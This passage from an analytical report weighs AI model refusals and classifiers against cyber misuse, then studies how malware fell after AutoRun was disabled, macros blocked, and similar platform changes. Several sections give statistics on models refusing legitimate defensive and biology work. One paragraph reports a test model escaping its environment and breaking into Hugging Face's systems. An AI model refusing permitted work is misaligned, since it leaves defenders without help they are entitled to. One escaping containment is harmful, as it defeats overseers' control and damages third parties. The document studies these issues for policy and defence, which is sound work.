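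Anthropic uses similar reasoning to decide what Fable 5 should block. Its classifiers target the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, fewer flaws are worth withholding.

### What misusers do after a refusal or a ban

Good evidence on how well refusals hold against determined people is hard to collect because a provider can't see what customers do after they leave. The clearest observations are of people who stayed, such as a network that replaced its banned Anthropic accounts with new ones.

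Cisco's threat research group, Talos, states that state-backed hackers who lost access to leading hosted models "simply moved their research to self-hosted, unconstrained models". Talos gives no names or numbers, and the statement comes from an opinion piece that urges security teams to control their own models. The move is still plausible. Talos points out that attackers often don't need to remove a model's refusals, because they can choose a model that refuses less.

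FAR.AI similarly thinks a refused attacker will probably try several models, and may find a weak one, settle for a less harmful plan or attract enough attention to get caught. On this view, the safety of all the leading models depends largely on the weakest one the attacker can reach. The July results make that worrying, because a user who couldn't break Fable 5 could have turned to Grok 4.5 for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two.

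An attacker who has to leave Astra must settle for a weaker model and may also need to rebuild the code that connected Astra to the rest of the operation. These setbacks matter little for routine fraud, but they could be enough to stop an attack on a well-defended target, at least until open-weight models catch up.

### What over-refusal costs security professionals

Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. A company may hire penetration testers to break into its network and report how they did it, and a programmer may need a working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. Anthropic blocks the use of Fable 5 for penetration testing and for developing such attacks, and says it expects to do so until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

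Anthropic also knowingly blocks a good deal of work that it considers harmless. Its classifiers pass only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic calls the band of acceptable requests they block the "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's list of benign work includes investigating a break-in and taking malware apart to see how it works, but the classifiers can still block both.

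In July 2026 a refusal hindered the response to a real break-in. An unreleased OpenAI model, running in a test with its safeguards deliberately removed, escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Talos reports that when Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Most victims would have struggled to make the same switch because they don't have Hugging Face's experience running open-weight models. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready.

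OpenAI's tests give an idea of how much defensive work the default settings prevent. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a working demonstration of a software flaw. With the access OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. The model was already capable of most of this work. OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks not directly related to cybersecurity.

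Models also refuse some harmless requests about biology. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1 percent of harmless requests and Astra refused 4.7 percent. Astra refused about 17 more of every 100 harmful requests than its predecessor did, and about 4 more of every 100 harmless ones. That may be a good tradeoff for requests related to biological weapons, even if mistaken refusals outnumber correct ones in practice, as with the email filter.

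Some of this burden is avoidable. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted this statement but still found the filters "quite sensitive." Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced a change that cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in its tests, which would help people asking about lab results or symptoms, among others. If the revised filter still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier biology-related switches were unnecessary.

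### What refusals do well

Refusals are quick to introduce and reach every user of a hosted model at once. A model provider can update its safeguards on its own, whereas a bank that wants to stop a new kind of fraud may need the cooperation of other banks, phone companies and the police. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks.

They also cost fairly little compared with the model itself. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $1.4 million. Rescorla estimates that training a model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The $1.4 million excludes staff and outside testers, as well as the burden that mistaken refusals place on customers.

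Refusals probably work best against people with little skill or patience. Someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse may give up when the model declines, and a novice is unlikely to repeat what took an AISI expert seven hours. This protection requires effort from the provider. FAR.AI found that about 15 minutes of searching online was enough to find the components of some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models.

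Refusals can at best delay more capable attackers. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of an ability and when attackers can use it cheaply. During its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both. OpenAI had it write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Once users install the patches, an open-weight model that rediscovers the same flaws next year will be of little use against them.

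## What happened to malware when Microsoft turned off AutoRun and blocked macros?

Patching a computer protects it whichever AI model an attacker uses, and so does switching off a risky default setting. Most people never change the defaults, so one company can alter how hundreds of millions of computers behave. Microsoft changed its defaults to turn off AutoRun in Windows in 2011 and to block macros in Office in 2022, because malware relied on both features. Neither case involved AI, but both produced useful data on how attackers respond when a platform changes.

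### When a platform change deserves the credit

Malware declines for many reasons, such as police arresting a gang, antivirus companies getting better at detecting its software, or people buying newer computers. A drop after a platform change is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the change caused it.

If the change caused the drop in malware, the drop should have begun soon after the change reached users or attackers learned it was coming. It should also be larger on systems that got the change than on systems that didn't. The malware should have needed the feature Microsoft turned off or blocked, and other explanations should fit the data less well.

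Comparing updated and un-updated computers is usually most informative, because an arrest or a new antivirus product would affect both. But people who install updates may also be more careful in other ways, which would make the change look more effective than it was. If the malware spreads from machine to machine, protecting some computers also reduces infections on the others, which makes the change look less effective than it was.

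Even a change that passes this test may only have displaced the attacks.

### How a USB stick could start a program

AutoRun was a convenience for people who didn't know how to install software. A CD could carry a small text file, autorun.inf, that named the program Windows should start when someone inserted the disc. A related feature, AutoPlay, showed a menu of things to do with the disc, and Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains that Windows read the same file to add entries to that menu. Microsoft later extended AutoRun to USB sticks and other external drives. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, warned in *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* that plugging in a device could run code unexpectedly, and that Microsoft's instructions for turning the feature off didn't fully work.

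This suited worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. An infected computer wrote the worm and an autorun.inf file onto every USB stick plugged into it. When the owner plugged the stick into another computer, Windows either started the worm or offered it in the menu.

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of PCs, added the entry "Open folder to view files" to the AutoPlay menu, where it looked like a normal Windows option. According to Dark Reading (2009), people who chose it installed the worm without knowing. So AutoRun malware sometimes needed a click, but the victim didn't have to believe a story or ignore a warning.

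Conficker spread through AutoRun on USB sticks and shared network drives, but it also guessed passwords and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in October 2008. Pierre-Marc Bureau, a researcher at the security company ESET, told Dark Reading that disabling AutoRun would therefore "not solve the Conficker problem".

### The same fix, first optional and then automatic

In April 2009 Microsoft announced that Windows 7, then nearly finished, would ignore AutoRun on USB sticks but not on CDs and DVDs. Later that year it released the same change for Windows XP and Vista, but people had to find the update and download it themselves.

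*Breaking up the Romance between Malware and Autorun* (2011), by Microsoft's Holly Stewart, reports that detections of worms the company recognized by their AutoRun behavior kept rising, from 1.26 million in the first quarter of 2010 to 3.31 million in the fourth. Some of that growth may reflect more people running Microsoft's antivirus software, but there is no sign that the optional fix was working.

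Microsoft hesitated to force the change because AutoRun had legitimate uses. Adam Shostack, who announced the automatic update for Microsoft in February 2011, wrote that the company didn't want to shut the feature off "without a conversation". Hardware makers had objected, and some needed time to redesign products that relied on AutoRun. A few switched to USB sticks that identify themselves to Windows as CD drives, on which AutoRun still worked.

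In the February release, Microsoft moved the existing update into Windows Update, the service that installs updates automatically, without adding any new protection. More than 500 million computers had received it by the time Microsoft reviewed the results later that year. The change caused honest users little inconvenience. Some USB drives no longer offered to install their software, so people had to open the installer by hand, and Microsoft published a tool for anyone who wanted the old behavior back.

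### How far infections fell

Microsoft measured the result with its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that scans more than 600 million computers each month and removes common malware. Microsoft published two sets of figures, which news reports often mixed together. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) compared infection rates in May 2011 with those of 2010. The second set, reported in Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011), compared May with January, the last month before the update, and gave separate figures for each service pack (a numbered bundle of updates for a version of Windows).

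| Windows version | Fall from 2010 rate to May 2011 | Fall from January to May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| XP | 59% | 62% (Service Pack 3) |
| Vista | 74% | 68% (Service Pack 1), 82% (Service Pack 2) |

Both columns show infections per computer scanned, and only for malware that used AutoRun. People replacing XP machines with Windows 7 ones doesn't affect these rates the way it would affect a simple count of infections.

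The raw counts also fell, from a peak of about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 to a little more than 400,000 in May 2011, according to The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*. That is a drop of almost 80 percent, but it is measured from a peak eight months before the update. The same article gives a fairer comparison: XP and Vista had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before it.

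### Did the update cause the fall?

The drop began almost immediately after the February update, which is consistent with the update having caused it. Windows 7 offers a comparison because it had ignored AutoRun on USB sticks from the start, so the update changed nothing there.

*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 11* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) compares changes in infections across Windows versions for Rimecud, one of the worms that used AutoRun most. Infections fell by 2.7 per 1,000 scanned computers on XP Service Pack 3 and by 1.3 and 2.2 on the two Vista service packs, but by only 0.1 on Windows 7. Meanwhile, several other worms and viruses became more common on Windows 7, and most of those also increased on XP and Vista. This pattern makes it hard to attribute the result to a general decline in malware or to an unrelated event, such as the takedown of the Rustock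 spam network that March.

Windows 7 had fewer infections to begin with, though, so its fall can't be compared directly with XP's. Before the update, XP users were nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to catch one of the AutoRun worms. If that ratio held for Rimecud, a fall of 0.1 on Windows 7 was proportionally equal to a fall of about 1 on XP, where the actual fall was 2.7. Rimecud's proportional decline on Windows 7 may therefore have been about a third of its decline on XP, even though Windows 7 didn't change.

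Windows XP with Service Pack 2 ought to be a better comparison. It was as exposed as the rest of XP, but Microsoft no longer supported it and never sent it the update. Accounts of Microsoft's chart disagree, however. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reported that infections on XP Service Pack 2 changed little. An anonymous commenter on *Windows Much Safer After Microsoft Killed Autorun*, a Tom's Hardware discussion of the same chart, asked why that version had improved so much when nobody had changed it. A forum comment is poor evidence, but if the commenter read the chart correctly, the figures for updated computers overstate the update's effect, because computers without it improved too.

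The update could still have caused the fall. Once updated computers stopped catching worms, they also stopped copying them onto USB sticks, so un-updated computers would have met fewer infected sticks. In a blog post quoted by Computerworld, Stewart wrote that infection attempts also dropped on computers that already had Microsoft's antivirus software, and compared the effect to secondhand smoke. Antivirus software logs the attempts it blocks, so those computers must have been meeting fewer worms. A Japanese-language post, Microsoft's *Windowsの自動実行機能 (Autorun) の無効化の効果について考える* (2011), put the drop in detections on business computers at about 80 percent.

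There was already good evidence for the mechanism before the update. Stewart found that in an average month of 2010, 13 percent of XP users and 9 percent of Windows 7 users who ran Microsoft's antivirus software encountered one of these worms, so XP users encountered them about 1.4 times as often. But XP users were infected nearly ten times as often, so something about Windows 7 was stopping infections after contact. Its handling of AutoRun was an obvious candidate, although Windows 7 had other security improvements, and Stewart cautioned that causation was hard to prove.

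### Why nobody could count AutoRun infections

Most of these worms had several ways to spread, and an infected computer rarely shows which one succeeded. When Shostack announced the update, he said Microsoft knew how many infected machines had malware that used AutoRun, but not how many had caught it through AutoRun. He thought good data on that was probably impossible to get.

Faulhaber and colleagues dealt with the problem by dividing each worm's infections equally among its known methods. Out of every 100 Conficker infections, they assigned 25 to the Windows flaw, 25 to password guessing, 25 to AutoRun on removable drives and 25 to AutoRun on network drives. Across the 27 most common malware families, they attributed 26 percent of infections in the first half of 2011 to removable drives and 17 percent to network drives. These figures mostly reflect the equal split. If Conficker really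 spread mainly by guessing passwords, they would not show it.

By this estimate, turning off AutoRun should have removed about half of Conficker's infections. Infections from AutoRun malware as a whole fell by 62 to 82 percent. AutoRun may have mattered more than an equal split assumes, or the losses may have compounded. Suppose each infected computer infects 1.2 others before someone cleans it, and half of those infections go through AutoRun. New infections then grow by a fifth each round. Without AutoRun, each computer infects only 0.6 others, and after five rounds new infections fall to about 8 percent of their starting number. A worm can therefore nearly die out even when it still has other ways to spread.

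The update probably caused most of the fall, though its exact share is unknowable. The timing, the contrast with Windows 7 and the drop in blocked attempts all support this conclusion, and no rival explanation accounts for all three.

### Where the worms went next

Some malware authors looked for a replacement for AutoRun. In mid-2010, researchers discovered that Stuxnet, a worm that analysts believe attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program, exploited a flaw in how Windows displays shortcuts. A user only had to open a folder containing a specially made shortcut, and Windows would load the malicious file while drawing the icon. Several older malware families that had relied on AutoRun added this trick, and detections rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011, just after the AutoRun update.

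That looks like displacement, but it was limited. Microsoft had patched the shortcut flaw in August 2010, so computers that installed updates automatically were protected from both methods. The number of detections also overstates the problem, since a computer that encountered the exploit reported it eight times on average. Infection rates on XP and Vista still fell overall. Those rates exclude most adware, which was growing quickly at the time, but that growth began in 2010, before the update.

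Four months after Microsoft's update turned off AutoRun, ESET's *Threats in June* (2011) still ranked AutoRun malware first in Europe. Later, in Infosecurity Magazine's *ESET’s latest ThreatSense Report shows that business still doesn’t patch*, ESET's David Harley said that the change had made a real difference, but that AutoRun malware and Conficker were still the two most prevalent threats. He blamed unpatched computers. IT Business Edge's *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* described a later resurgence, which experts attributed to unpatched machines, shared folders and social media.

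These rankings are compatible with Microsoft's figures. An antivirus program reports a worm whenever it finds one on a USB stick, even if the worm could not have run on that computer. People keep old sticks for years, so detections can remain common long after infections have become rare.

### What macros do, and how they came back

A macro is a series of commands that automates a repeated task in a program such as Word or Excel. An accountant might use one to reformat the same sales report every month. A macro can also download and run other software, so a document containing one can deliver malware.

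Macro viruses were common in the 1990s. Opening an infected Word document could run the virus, which then copied itself into other documents. Microsoft added warnings, and later versions of Office kept macros off until the user allowed them. By the first half of 2011, Faulhaber and colleagues attributed only 0.3 percent of the infections they analyzed to macros.

But Office still let users turn macros on with a click, so attackers began persuading them to do it. They emailed fake invoices or delivery notices that appeared to be locked, with instructions to enable macros to read them. By 2022 this was one of the standard ways to break into a company. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) described both criminals and state-backed groups using macros prolifically. Although a permission prompt is a fairly good defense against a virus that spreads by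 itself, it does little to stop a person who can give the user a reason to agree.

### The block of 2022

Microsoft set out to remove that choice for files from the internet. In October 2021 it announced that it would disable an old type of Excel macro, and in February 2022 that it would block the more common type, written in the language Visual Basic for Applications.

The macro block depends on a hidden label called the Mark of the Web. When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows adds the label to record that the file came from the internet. Office now checks for the label before running a macro. If it finds one, it blocks the macro and shows a warning, and the user can no longer turn the macro on with a single click. A determined user can still remove the label, and a company can choose a different policy for its staff.

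Blocking macros was harder on honest users than the AutoRun update, because many businesses send each other spreadsheets with macros. In July 2022 Microsoft reversed the block after some customers complained. Security experts objected strongly, and Microsoft reinstated the block later that month.

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), a report by the email security company Proofpoint, found that the number of campaigns using macro attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using container files and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. Container files hold other files, and include compressed archives and disk images, which behave like virtual CDs. Campaigns using shortcuts rose by 1,675 percent from October, and at least ten groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using them since February.

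Attackers could use container files and shortcuts to get around the block. Windows labeled the container as coming from the internet, but often didn't label the files inside it. An attacker could put the usual macro document in a disk image, and Office would treat the document like a file from the user's own computer. Or the attacker could skip macros and use the container to deliver a shortcut that ran malware when the victim double-clicked it.

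### Did attackers give up macros because of the block?

The mechanism is convincing because attackers moved to exactly the file types that got around the label. But most of the period Proofpoint studied came before many users had the block, which Microsoft was still rolling out that autumn. Attackers seem to have responded to the announcements, which makes sense for people running a business, so the data can't show a sudden drop on the day the block arrived.

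The macro block also lacks a comparison group like Windows 7 or XP Service Pack 2. Neither Proofpoint nor Sophos, another security company that looked into the question, compared offices that had the block with offices that didn't. Such a comparison might not have shown much, because a criminal who emails 10,000 companies can't tell which of them have the new version of Office, so a method that fails at many of them is worth dropping for all.

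One large group can also distort the totals. Proofpoint found that use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the gang behind the Emotet malware was busy that month. Emotet's activity dropped in April.

It matters more whether malicious email decreased overall, but Proofpoint's two percentages can't show that because they start from different numbers. If there were 100 macro campaigns in October 2021, a fall of 66 percent leaves 34. If there were also 20 campaigns using containers and shortcuts, a rise of 175 percent brings them to 55, and the total drops from 120 to 89. But if there were 60, they grow to 165, and the total rises from 160 to 199. With about 38, the total would stay the same. Proofpoint also counted campaigns rather than victims, and a single campaign may send a few dozen emails or a few million.

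Data from Sophos suggests that the shift was real but uneven. Wixey reported in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* that detections of the Office file types most often used for macros declined between April and September 2022, while detections of disk images increased. Detections of unusual archive formats rose until mid-June and then followed no clear trend. Those of common formats such as ZIP barely changed, apart from a spike in September. Wixey said it was "hard to say" whether archives were making up for the lost macros.

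The block did make attacks more cumbersome. In one that Wixey described, a phishing email led to a file-sharing site that supplied a disk image containing a shortcut. The shortcut started a script, which loaded the malware. Each extra step is another chance for the victim to lose interest or for security software to detect the attack. Software makers also began to address the loss of the internet label. For example, the archive program 7-Zip added an option to pass the label on to extracted files, though it is off by default.

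### From attachments to ClickFix

ClickFix needs no attachment. The victim visits a web page that shows a fake "prove you are human" test, browser update or meeting error. The page copies a command to the victim's clipboard and gives instructions for fixing the supposed problem. The victim is told to press the Windows key and R, which opens a box for starting programs by typing (the Run dialog), then paste the command and press Enter. The command downloads malware, often straight into memory, where it leaves no file for antivirus software to scan. Because the user ran the command with Windows' own tools, many security products treat it as legitimate.

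ClickFix appeared in late 2023 and early 2024, according to RH-ISAC's *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments* (2026), a review by a security association for retail and hospitality companies. The review cites ESET's figure of a 517 percent increase in ClickFix activity between late 2024 and the first half of 2025. State-backed groups from Russia, Iran and North Korea have also used it. Some added ClickFix to attacks they were already running and kept the later steps. Ready-made kits cost from $250 a month to $1,800 for a lifetime license, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to write malware.

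Blocking macros doesn't seem to have left attackers short of ways to get a willing user to run their code. They used disk images and shortcuts before ClickFix appeared almost two years later. Given that gap, the macro block is too simple an explanation for ClickFix, which also gets around email filters and browser protections that have nothing to do with macros.

How common ClickFix appears to be depends on which attacks are counted. Microsoft (2025) found that ClickFix was the entry method in 47 percent of the attacks that its Defender Experts service notified customers about over the previous year, ahead of phishing at 35 percent. The same report also covers cases handled by Microsoft's incident response team, which companies call after a serious break-in. Attacks on internet-facing software and the use of valid accounts each made up 11 percent of those cases, other social engineering 10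 percent and phishing 6 percent. ClickFix wasn't a separate category, and the team identified no entry method in a fifth of cases.

The 2026 figures vary in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (2026) reported that the security company ReliaQuest ranked ClickFix first among malware delivery methods between March and May. A month later, Palmer (2026), in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks*, reported that phishing was the most common entry method in the break-ins Cisco Talos had investigated. In Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), 19 percent of ransomware cases in the third quarter began with malware, mostly delivered by ClickFix, while 28 percent began with an attack on an exposed service.

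These companies count alerts, investigations or insurance-related cases among their own customers. None of the figures measures how many people were harmed, and an attack that a service detects and stops counts the same as one that empties a bank account. The figures show that ClickFix is a leading method, but not whether more people get infected now than when attackers commonly used macros.

### Why AutoRun malware shrank and macro attackers moved on

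Turning off AutoRun and blocking macros each made a popular method of spreading malware much less useful. The results differed largely because of who was spreading the malware.

AutoRun worms spread by themselves. Their authors could release new versions, and some did, but the copies already on USB sticks kept relying on AutoRun after it had stopped working. The people running macro campaigns wrote new emails, read Microsoft's announcements and could change the attachment before the next mailing. They had to launch each mailing anyway, so changing it took little extra work.

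Attackers who had relied on AutoRun also had worse replacements than those who had relied on macros. AutoRun still worked on CDs, but Shostack pointed out that people burn CDs much less often than they plug in USB sticks. A stick that pretended to be a CD drive would have worked too, but Windows takes the device type from the hardware, so a worm couldn't turn an ordinary stick into a fake CD drive just by copying files onto it. The shortcut flaw worked only on computers that had missed a patch. Someone sending macros by email could switch to a disk image with almost no effort and keep the same mailing list, cover story and malware.

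Persuasion may matter most, because someone who would turn on macros to read an invoice will probably also open a disk image, or paste a command to get past a fake test. Blocking macros removed one of many instructions an attacker could give that person. AutoRun worms needed at most a click on a familiar-looking menu, and once Windows stopped offering that option, they had no way to get the user to do anything else.

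This distinction matters for AI misuse because language models are persuasive. Microsoft reports that 54 percent of recipients clicked on AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12 percent for standard ones. If results like that hold up outside tests, defenses that depend on the user's judgment will get weaker as models improve. Better writing wouldn't help a worm spread from a USB stick if Windows won't run it.

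Defenders can try to block ClickFix the way Microsoft blocked AutoRun malware, by removing the tools it uses. Apple added a feature that checks commands pasted into Terminal, the Mac's command window, and warns the user if they look malicious. Attackers responded by sending victims to Script Editor, another built-in program that runs commands. Other variants use the address bar of Windows' file browser. RH-ISAC recommends that companies remove the Run dialog, block one of the Windows programs that ClickFix commands often use, and restrict what scripts can do. Most office workers would never miss these features, though IT staff would need exceptions. But as long as each company has to make these changes itself, they have the same weakness as the AutoRun fix of 2009, which made little visible difference until Microsoft installed it for everyone.

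## Which other kinds of malware faded when a platform or a distribution channel changed?

Turning off AutoRun curbed malware more than blocking macros did, but two cases can't show which result is typical. At least five other kinds of malware declined after the technology they relied on changed: boot-sector viruses, network worms, exploit kits, modem diallers and premium-SMS trojans. Some of these changes were deliberate defenses, but others, such as the end of the floppy disk, had little to do with security.

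### Boot-sector viruses and the floppy disk

Early PCs started by running a short program stored in a disk's boot sector, and boot-sector viruses hid there. If someone started a PC with an infected floppy in the drive, the virus copied itself to the hard disk, and from there to most floppies used in the machine.

*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) draws on six years of virus incidents logged by the authors' laboratory at IBM among several hundred thousand office PCs. In 1992, boot-sector viruses and file viruses, which attach themselves to programs, caused about equal numbers of incidents. By mid-1995, boot-sector viruses caused nearly 90 percent of incidents.

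Windows explains most of that shift. Many PC owners moved from plain DOS to Windows 3.0 and 3.1 in the early 1990s. In IBM's tests, Windows often wouldn't start on a machine with a typical file virus in memory, so owners had to remove the virus to get back to work, even if they didn't know it was there. Windows usually ran normally with a boot-sector virus, so nobody noticed the infection. Jerusalem, one of the most common file viruses of 1990, turned up only five times in IBM's sample in 1994.

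White and colleagues modeled a virus as having a birth rate, at which an infected computer infects others, and a death rate, at which people find and clean infected computers. In the simplest model of this kind, the share of computers infected settles at

1 − (death rate ÷ birth rate)

and the virus dies out if the death rate is the higher of the two. With a birth rate of 10 and a death rate of 8, a fifth of computers stay infected. Raising the death rate by a quarter is enough to wipe the virus out. Turning off AutoRun lowered the birth rate of worms, whereas Windows 3.1 raised the death rate of file viruses, by accident.

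White and colleagues made antivirus software and admitted they would have liked to credit it with the decline. But even old antivirus programs detected all the common viruses of both types, so better protection should have reduced both. Antivirus use also surged in early 1992, after the press predicted that a virus named Michelangelo would destroy the data on up to millions of PCs on March 6. People queued around the block for the software and found many viruses, mostly not Michelangelo, but incidents dipped for only a few months and then rose again.

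The IBM researchers predicted in 1994 that file viruses would keep declining and boot-sector viruses would keep spreading, and both happened. In 1995 they predicted that boot-sector viruses would decline too, as people moved to newer systems such as Windows 95 and exchanged files over the internet instead of on floppies. Part of the reason, according to a technical guide from O'Reilly, is that the new Windows disk driver stopped most viruses from writing to a floppy's boot sector. By 2000, boot-sector viruses were "practically off the map", according to Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses*, which summarizes an industry survey.

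Yet total infections in the same survey rose from 10 per 1,000 PCs a month in early 1996 to 91 in early 2000, as macro viruses and viruses that emailed themselves replaced boot-sector viruses. The increase might have been even larger if boot-sector viruses had survived.

### Network worms and the Windows firewall

Blaster, which appeared in August 2003, spread without a floppy disk or a click. It sent a specially made message to any Windows computer it could reach and used a flaw in how Windows handled the message to install itself. Microsoft had released a patch almost four weeks earlier, but Blaster infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week. Sasser caused similar trouble in 2004.

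That August, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. According to CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004), the update turned on a firewall in almost all configurations to block incoming network traffic, but the changes might interfere with some programs. Microsoft evidently accepted that risk, as it later did with AutoRun.

The security company Symantec counted the computers scanning the internet for new victims on behalf of botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. CRN's *Symantec* reports that the count fell from 30,000 a day in the first half of 2004 to 5,000 in the second, with most of the drop in mid-August. The lower figure is probably the level after the drop and not a six-month average, since the seven weeks before the drop, at 30,000 a day, would alone bring that average to about 8,000. Most of the lost scanning had targeted two entry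 points that the new firewall closed to the internet by default, so the timing of the drop is less likely to be a coincidence.

The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, estimated at about the same time that botnets might control a million machines. Both findings can be right, because a hijacked computer can send spam without scanning for victims.

*Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Microsoft's removal tool made 79 percent of its Blaster removals on the original Windows XP, 21 percent on Service Pack 1 and almost none on Service Pack 2. However, Service Pack 2 also contained the patch for Blaster's flaw, so these figures can't separate the patch's effect from the firewall's. Newer network flaws in Windows are a better test of the firewall. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* noted that these flaws had led to no significant worms, and gave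 much of the credit to the firewall, which would stop nearly all such attacks in its default setting.

The benefit seems to have extended beyond worms. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports Microsoft's malware removal figures, adjusted for how often each version of Windows ran the removal tool. Service Pack 2 accounted for 3 percent of cleanups and the two older versions of XP for 63 percent, so the older versions averaged about ten times the rate of Service Pack 2. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report, said he couldn't claim that Service Pack 2 was the only reason, because its users might also be more careful.

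Criminals still had other ways in. Of the 5.7 million computers the tool had cleaned by March 2006, 62 percent had a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. Network worms also came back at least once, in 2008, with Conficker, which could get past a firewall by spreading on USB sticks.

### Exploit kits, Flash and the arrests of 2016

Exploit kits infected computers through web browsers. Criminals hid them on hacked websites or behind advertisements. When someone loaded the page, the kit checked the browser and add-ons such as Flash and Java for known flaws, then used a matching attack to install malware, usually without a click. Angler, the leading kit, had compromised nearly 100,000 websites at its peak, according to The Register's *Demise of Angler, the world's worst exploit kit, still shrouded in mystery* (2016).

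Exploit kits then declined quickly. Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017) reports that the security company Trend Micro counted 27 million attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* (2017) found that exploit kit activity fell 94 percent between January and May 2016 and was still about a tenth of its old level a year later.

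Arrests are a rival explanation. In June 2016 Russian authorities arrested about 50 people connected with Lurk, malware used to steal some $45 million from Russian financial institutions. Angler disappeared almost immediately afterward, and Cisco Talos researchers linked the two events, according to Security Affairs. The Register noted that not everyone was convinced of the link. Kaspersky Lab, which investigated the Lurk gang, concluded that the gang had developed and run Angler.

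The arrests probably can't account for the whole decline. SecurityWeek put Angler's share of exploit-kit traffic at around two thirds in early 2016, so removing Angler alone would have cut traffic by about that much, not by 94 percent. The dates don't fit well either, because the drop Proofpoint measured was complete by May. But Trend Micro saw the sharpest fall in the second half of the year, so it isn't certain whether the arrests or the decline came first. Two other big kits also shut down that year. Nuclear's operators had nearly stopped before the arrests, and Neutrino became inactive after Cisco and the web company GoDaddy disrupted many of the malicious advertisements that sent it traffic.

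The arrests don't explain why nobody took Angler's place. When one criminal supplier disappears, its rivals usually pick up its customers, as Tycoon2FA probably did after earlier takedowns. But Proofpoint saw only moderate growth in the surviving kits and blamed a shortage of usable flaws. A kit makes its money between the discovery of a flaw and the day most people install the patch. By May 2017, no major kit had added a newly patched flaw for a year, so almost any computer updated within that year was safe from the commercial kits.

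Several platform changes had given exploit kits fewer chances to attack through Flash. Proofpoint's *Where have all exploit kits gone* cites data from the security company Qualys showing that people patched Flash flaws about 40 percent faster in 2016 than in 2015. Browsers also began requiring a click before running Flash, which limited many attacks, according to BetaNews' *Top vulnerabilities shift focus from Adobe to Microsoft*. As websites abandoned Flash, the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day fell from 80 to 17 percent in three years, according to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*. Adobe didn't end support for Flash until 2020, long after most of the decline in exploit kits, so the end of support can't have caused that decline.

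The best evidence for the platform explanation comes from one campaign. Proofpoint found that it sent Internet Explorer users to an exploit kit but tried to trick Chrome users into installing the malware themselves, because almost nobody had managed to exploit Chrome. The same criminals were attacking both groups, so arrests can't explain the difference. As more people switched to Chrome, kits had fewer potential victims. Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit* (2017) put the combined share of Internet Explorer 11 and its successor, Edge, at only 19 percent of desktop browsing in May 2017.

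Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also recorded where exploit kit customers went. Traffic to Rig, by then the leading kit, fell by about half when one long-running campaign ended in March 2017. It halved again when another campaign, EITest, switched to fake technical support scams, which warned people that their computer was infected. Other criminals went back to email, often with macros. Unit 42's *Rig EK One Year Later* found 92 percent fewer Rig sessions in January 2018 than in January 2017.

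Exploit kits have since reappeared on phones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits for iPhones. A surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in early 2025. Suspected Russian spies used it next, and by the end of the year Chinese criminals were using it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. A language model may have written some of the comments in the criminals' code. The kit doesn't work on the latest version of iOS. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* describes another iPhone kit, which researchers reported in the same month as Coruna.

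AI may strain this defense more than the others. Exploit kits declined partly because new flaws were scarce, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can now find unknown flaws. If attackers find them faster than software makers can patch and users can update, kits could become profitable again.

### Diallers and premium-SMS trojans

A modem dialler made a computer's dial-up modem call a premium-rate number. The charge appeared on the victim's phone bill, and the phone company passed part of it to whoever rented the number. A broadband connection doesn't place phone calls, so a dialler earned nothing once its victim had unplugged the modem. There are no reliable figures on how quickly diallers declined, and stricter rules on premium-rate numbers could also have contributed.

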